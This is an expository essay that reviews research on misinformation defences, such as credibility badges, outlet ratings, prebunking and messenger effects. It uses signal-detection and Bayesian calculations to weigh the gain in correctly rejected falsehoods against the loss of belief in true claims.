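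| Claim on the website | No warning (ratio of 4) | Website seems uninformative (ratio of 1) | Website seems anti-reliable (ratio of 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 63% | 30% | 10% |
| True | 90% | 70% | 37% |

A reader who comes to see the website as uninformative returns to her priors, which in this example favour the truth on both claims. If she comes to see it as anti-reliable, she becomes even less likely to believe the false claim, but she also starts to doubt the true one, which she would have believed if the website had never mentioned it. Someone who wanted her to doubt a safe vaccine could then have the website praise it.

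If the warning raises only her threshold for answering "true", her beliefs stay at 63 and 90 per cent, but she becomes less likely to call either claim true. In Ecker and colleagues' experiments, attacks on sources helped even though they came after the claims. If trust worked only through prior belief, a warning at that stage would not help.

### The cost of general distrust

Many campaigns name no source and tell people to be on their guard in general, although most of what people read is true. Suppose that 90 of every 100 statements people read are true, and that such a campaign makes them stricter by about as much as distrust did in the earlier signal detection example. They now accept 60 per cent of true statements instead of 75, and 30 per cent of false ones instead of 46.

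| | Statements | Believed before | Believed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90 | 67.5 | 54.0 | −13.5 |
| False | 10 | 4.6 | 3.0 | −1.6 |

People avoid 1.6 false beliefs but lose 13.5 true ones. They judge about 61 statements correctly, down from 73 before the campaign. With these acceptance rates, being stricter reduces mistakes only if at least 48 per cent of the statements are false. It could still be worthwhile if believing a falsehood does more than eight times as much harm as doubting a truth.

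The same increase in strictness helps when people apply it to an unreliable source. If 70 of a website's 100 statements are false, a reader who becomes stricter about it believes 11.2 fewer false statements and 4.5 fewer true ones.

Experiments in 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong suggest that efforts to counter misinformation can also reduce belief in true claims. Participants saw Facebook-style posts containing fact-checks, tips on judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, with two versions of each. They then rated true and false claims on a four-point scale. In the United States, five of the six versions reduced belief in false claims, but four reduced belief in true claims. In Poland, only the two fact-checks reduced belief in false claims, while four versions reduced belief in true ones. None had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants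 were younger.

One American fact-check that emphasised the politician behind a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and true ones by 0.11, which made people better at telling them apart. But someone who reads nine true claims for every false one would still lose almost three times as much belief in true claims, in total, as in false ones. Emphasising the claim instead of the politician avoided a clear loss of belief in true claims in the United States but not in Poland. All the American effects had disappeared a week later.

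In a pilot experiment with 1,252 Americans, Sherlock, Hopkins and Moore (*Who are Effective and Trustworthy Messengers for Election-Related Communications?*) showed some participants digital-literacy tips, including "People lie on the internet" and advice to ask what an author has to gain. The tips lowered ratings of true election headlines and had no clear effect on ratings of false ones.

### Telling better judgment from stricter judgment

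A useful defence should leave people with more true beliefs as well as fewer false ones. Allred and colleagues define cognitive security as the degree to which people use truthful, constructive information over other information to make accurate judgments and decisions. Someone who believed nothing would resist every lie but would not be secure by this definition.

In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng propose testing a defence in two steps. Researchers should first check whether people accept fewer false claims, and then whether this is because they became better at telling true claims from false ones (truth sensitivity), more reluctant to accept claims in general, or less biased towards claims that suit their own views. An experiment therefore needs claims that agree with participants' opinions as well as claims that don't. A defence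 should never reduce truth sensitivity, but it can help without raising it. For example, if people can already tell true political claims from false ones but accept whatever favours their party, the best defence would reduce that bias.

Many studies use a simpler measure, the average rating of true claims minus that of false ones. Higham and colleagues show that this difference can grow even if people have only become stricter. A reader with a truth sensitivity of 0.78 who accepts 97.5 per cent of true statements will also accept about 88 per cent of false ones, a gap of about 9 points. If she becomes much stricter and accepts 60 per cent of true statements and 30 per cent of false ones, the gap grows to 30 points, but her sensitivity stays the same.

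Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which combines results from every possible threshold. It is the chance that a person will rate a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment.

### Credibility badges

The credibility badges that Prike and colleagues tested, described earlier, improved people's judgment of claims and also changed how they behaved on the simulated network. People with badges liked and shared false posts less and flagged them more, with no clear change in how they treated true posts. This matters because people often share things without regard to truth. In a study of political information that Gawronski and colleagues describe, participants could tell true claims from false ones quite well, yet were about as likely to share false claims as true ones.

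The participants' own scores gave them a personal reason to be careful. Prike and colleagues also told some participants that spreading misinformation is wrong and that most Americans value accuracy. This message lowered belief in false claims, but only the badges clearly reduced how often participants shared them.

To find out whether people trusted the scores, researchers could compare true claims from accounts with low scores and false claims from accounts with high scores. If people relied on the scores, badges should make them doubt the true claims and believe the false ones. If the badges just encouraged people to think and read the comments, they should believe the true claims and doubt the false ones, regardless of the score.

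A real network would struggle to calculate fair scores, because nobody has checked most of the claims on it. Prike and colleagues suggest that a platform could adjust scores later, when fact-checkers reach a post, and that knowing this could happen might be enough to make people careful. They also point out that a satirist who shares obvious nonsense would be scored as a source of misinformation.

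### Outlet ratings in ordinary browsing

Rating a news outlet is easier than rating every account, because an outlet publishes enough for reviewers to judge its habits. Journalists at NewsGuard, an American company, score websites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects mistakes. The company's browser extension puts a green shield beside links to sites that score at least 60 and a red one beside links to the rest.

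Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in people's own browsers. In the summer of 2020, they encouraged a randomly chosen group of their American participants to install it. Four in five of those people had it working both at the start and three to four weeks later. In all, 3,337 people completed both surveys, and 968 let the researchers record which websites they visited.

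On average, the shields did not change which news sites people visited or how much they trusted the media. They also had no effect on belief in five widely shared statements about the Black Lives Matter movement and five about COVID-19, whether the statements were true or false. The study was large enough to rule out effects larger than about 0.07 standard deviations on beliefs and attitudes.

One reason is that most people had little to gain. More than 65 per cent of those with browsing records had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, the average score of the sites they visited did rise, by 5.4 per cent while they had the extension and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after its free ratings stopped. But Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and it rests on fewer than a hundred people.

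The median participant also spent only a few seconds a day looking at Google results pages, where people could compare shields. The survey covered claims that people could have heard anywhere, including from friends or on television, where they wouldn't see NewsGuard's ratings. The experiment therefore shows that giving the general public outlet ratings does little, but it leaves open whether readers heed a red shield when they see one beside a claim they were about to believe.

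Outlet ratings also miss most of what people see on social media. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) matched the links in posts on X against lists of reliable and unreliable publishers, and could label only about 2.2 per cent of the posts. Unlike fact-checks, though, ratings are available as soon as an outlet publishes a story.

### Teaching people what to expect

Prebunking means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. One form, inoculation, warns people that somebody may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example of the trick. Some inoculations are games, such as *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, and others are short videos.

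Researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. Gawronski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of earlier trials of inoculation games that found players became more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from false. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) then reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable content, without making them more inclined to reject everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier result.

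The larger analysis deserves more weight, but the reanalysis of the games compared true and fake items of a similar kind, and the benefit may depend on how closely the two resemble each other. Gawronski and colleagues also note that the original trials of the games didn't vary whether the news suited participants' views. Players may have learned to spot manipulation mainly when it came from the other side.

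*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) supports the more favourable view. It reports an October 2026 trial of 749 people, some of whom read a full briefing before judging claims. On a seven-point scale, belief in false claims averaged 3.03 without the briefing and 2.80 with it, while belief in true claims averaged 5.08 in both groups. The AUC was 0.76 without the briefing and 0.80 with it, so people who read it would rate a true claim above a false one about four more times in a hundred. The AUC was 0.78 for participants who received only a prompt about accuracy.

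Some of the gain may have come from differences between the people who finished in each group. The full-briefing group had 145 people and the group without a briefing had 155, and those with the briefing scored slightly higher on a test of careful reasoning (3.32 versus 3.02 out of 5). The typical participant also took about 33 minutes with the briefing, compared with 26 without it. But belief in true claims held steady, which counts strongly against the idea that people became stricter about all claims.

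### Do people need the warning or the facts?

Some prebunks also supply facts about the subject. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested such facts with and without a warning. They gave one group of Americans information on how officials keep elections secure, a second group the same information after a warning about people who spread falsehoods, and a third group unrelated material.

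The share of participants who believed false statements about elections fell from 19.5 per cent to 12.3 per cent when they were given facts with a warning, and to 10.6 per cent when they were given the facts alone. Among Republicans, it fell from 41.3 per cent to 24.4 and 19.7 per cent. Both versions also helped people recognise true statements. The facts alone improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud, while the facts with a warning clearly improved none. The two versions differed reliably on only one of the six, which is too little to conclude that the warning did harm, but it does seem to have been unnecessary.

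The accounts of trust suggest why a warning might make readers less likely to believe election officials. A reader who hears that people will try to mislead her about elections has a reason to doubt the next message on the subject, which comes from the officials. Facts about how officials check the votes give her a reason to reject particular false claims without lowering her trust in anyone.

Inoculation may also protect people by changing what they choose to read. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned participants about dubious experts, which put them off unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation. Someone who avoids an unreliable website won't read its claims there, but is no better prepared to resist them if a friend repeats them.

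The table compares how these defences affected belief.

| Defence | Participants | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility badges (Prike and colleagues) | 415 | Rose | Fell |
| Outlet ratings (Aslett and colleagues) | 3,337 | No change | No change |
| Full briefing (*A misinformation playbook*) | 749 in all groups | No change | Fell |
| Election facts without a warning (Carey and colleagues) | About 2,000 in all groups | Rose | Fell |
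| Digital-literacy tips (Sherlock and colleagues) | 1,252 in all groups | Fell | No clear change |
| Six fact-checks, tips and news reports in the United States | 2,008 | Fell with four of six | Fell with five of six |

The defences with the best results gave people something to judge claims by, such as a fact, an accurate comment or knowledge of a common trick. Telling people that others may be lying was less useful. The studies used different claims and scales, though, so the table can't show which defence has the largest effect.

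### Who should deliver the message?

Prebunks and corrections also come from a source, so their effect should depend on who delivers them. Carey and colleagues tested this in the United States before the 2022 midterm elections. Some participants read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Others read a prebunk based on material from the federal agency responsible for election security.

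Without either message, 71.8 per cent of participants accepted that Joe Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 76.1 per cent with the Republican sources and 75.4 per cent with the prebunk. Among Republicans, acceptance rose from 32.5 per cent to 43.8 per cent with the Republican sources and 38.5 per cent with the prebunk.

Bayes' rule explains why a speaker who goes against his own side should be persuasive. Suppose a voter thinks a Democratic official would call the election fair 95 per cent of the time if it was fair and 80 per cent of the time if it wasn't, so his statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. She thinks a Republican judge would call it fair 60 per cent of the time if it was and only 5 per cent of the time if it wasn't, which gives a ratio of 12. If she started out 30 per cent confident that the election was fair, the official's statement would raise her confidence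 to about 34 per cent and the judge's would raise it to about 84 per cent. The judge's statement is stronger evidence because his bias runs the other way, even if he is no more expert or honest than the official.

Such sources did not always have an advantage. In a similar experiment in Brazil, allies of Jair Bolsonaro vouched for the election he had lost, but a prebunk with facts about election security worked better on most measures. In the United States, most effects of the Republican sources were no longer detectable a month or more later, while the prebunk still reduced some beliefs about fraud.

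After their pilot, Sherlock and colleagues compared many more messengers. Local men, such as a pastor or an election official, improved people's judgment of headlines by up to 12 percentage points more than a typical voter or an institution did. This difference is large, but the ranking is uncertain because one of the experiments divided 618 people among 12 messengers, or about 50 each. The researchers also measured judgment by the difference between ratings of true and false headlines, which can change when people answer more strictly.

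Other evidence suggests that the messenger often matters little. In a 2024 experiment, 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland read false claims about climate change or COVID-19, and most also read a prebunk or a correction. Naming the European Commission as the source made no overall difference to how well the prebunks and corrections worked. A correction in the Commission's name did less to discredit the false article among people who distrusted the European Union, although the researchers measured that trust only afterwards. Both kinds of message explained what was wrong with the claims or the tactics behind them, so readers had reasons to doubt the claims besides trust in the Commission.

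### Faked credibility

If people rely on a trusted name, others have a reason to forge it. If a reader gives a newspaper a 0.9 chance of being reliable, its report has a likelihood ratio of 19 in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If she then learns that one in ten posts under its name is forged by somebody who answers at random, the chance that a given post is reliable falls to 0.81, and the ratio falls to about 9.5. The forgeries roughly halve the weight of the newspaper's genuine reports, even for a reader who never believes a forgery.

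In *Journalistic interventions matter*, Jia and Lee (2024) call for regulation of untrustworthy sources that pose as legitimate news outlets. Ratings are open to the same abuse, because people evidently act on inaccurate labels too. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), some participants saw labels from the news-rating service Ground News, while others saw the same labels reversed. In exploratory analyses, both sets of labels made people less willing to share headlines, and the reversed labels had the larger effect.

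### Attacks on truthful sources

Anyone can use the methods that discredit bad sources to discredit good ones. Participants in Ecker and colleagues' experiments could not check whether a source really had a conflict of interest, so a false accusation would presumably have worked as well as a true one. An attacker also has less work to do than a defender, because lowering trust in an election official weakens everything the official says later, while the defender may have to correct false claims one at a time.

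The change in trust can be large, as it was amid claims of fraud after the 2020 American election. According to figures that Carey and colleagues cite, confidence in the national vote count fell from 56 to 28 per cent among Trump's supporters and rose from 61 to 88 per cent among his opponents. Supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence, so the claims of fraud may not explain the whole fall. But a voter who no longer trusts the count has no obvious way to find out who won.

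General warnings can help an attacker if they make people less willing to accept claims of any kind. For example, someone who wants people to doubt a health ministry needs only to keep them from believing it, so he gains if they become suspicious of everyone.

### Trusted sources that make mistakes

Even honest, careful sources sometimes make mistakes, and high trust makes those mistakes more persuasive. If a reader gives a false claim a prior probability of 0.30, hearing it from a source with a ratio of 19 raises that probability to 0.89. Prike and colleagues warn that badges could backfire if a reputable news or scientific organisation spread a falsehood, because people would believe it more readily and might be harder to correct. They think the risk is low, since people usually pay more attention to a story's plausibility than to its source.

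The risk grows if trust is slow to change. In Olsson and Angere's model, a surprising claim reduces trust in a source less when the listener knows the source's record well. This protects a good newspaper from losing its readers over one odd but true report, but it also means a newspaper whose standards collapse can keep its influence for some time. A rating that reviewers rarely update would have the same weakness.

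### Raters whom people distrust

A rating is itself testimony, so a red shield lowers a reader's trust in a website only if she thinks the rater can tell good websites from bad ones. If she thinks the rater condemns websites for their politics, she may learn nothing about the website's accuracy from the shield. If she thinks the rater punishes websites for telling the truth, she may even take the shield as a recommendation.

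Jia and Lee asked 1,003 Americans how effective they thought fact-checking labels from different sources were. On a seven-point scale, labels from professional fact-checkers averaged 4.24, those from news organisations 4.12, those from algorithms 4.02 and those from other users 3.88. Republicans rated every kind lower than Democrats, and party made more difference than who produced the label. People who trusted the news media more rated every kind of label as more effective, so the people who most need help choosing sources may be the least willing to accept it.

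These are opinions about labels, and a label can influence people who doubt that it works. NewsGuard's experience also suggests that a rater can avoid outright hostility. At the time of Aslett and colleagues' experiment, NewsGuard gave green shields to Fox News and CNN, and red ones to the conservative Gateway Pundit and the liberal Daily Kos. Of the participants who installed the extension, 94 per cent felt neutral or positive about it, though they had already said they were willing to install one.

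### The case for raising trust

If most statements are true, raising trust in reliable sources may do more good than lowering trust in other sources. In the reverse of the earlier calculation, people who become less strict about what they believe gain far more true beliefs than false ones.

The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*, which describes the work of Gawronski and colleagues, reports that partisan bias more often makes people doubt the truth than believe falsehoods. If so, campaigns that encourage doubt address the less common mistake. But people mostly doubt claims that favour the other side, and a general appeal for more trust would also make them readier to accept claims that favour their own side, which they may already accept too easily. Confirmation from a source on the doubters' own side addresses the problem more directly, as when Republican judges confirm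 a Democrat's victory.

Trust in a truthful source can rise, at least briefly. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* reports an experiment with nearly 10,000 Americans. Learning that the vote count would take longer than expected lowered their trust in the election considerably, but a video that prepared people for the delay more than made up for this loss. Without the video, a delay may look like a sign of fraud. Once people know that honest counts are often slow, a delay no longer favours fraud over an honest count, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

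There are good objections to relying on this approach. The calculation counts every mistake equally, but believing one false claim about a cancer treatment can do more harm than doubting a dozen true stories about celebrities. It also assumes that nine statements in ten are true, which may suit the average person but not someone who gets most of her news from websites with red shields. More distrust could help her. Trust may also be hard to raise. In Aslett and colleagues' study, several weeks of green shields beside reliable outlets did not make people trust them more.

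The most serious objection is that an incompetent ministry can run the same advertisements as a competent one, and readers who respond to both will be no better at choosing between them. Information about how a source works is harder to misuse this way if people can check it. An election office that lets observers watch the count and publishes its audits gives voters a reason to trust it that an office with something to hide would struggle to copy.
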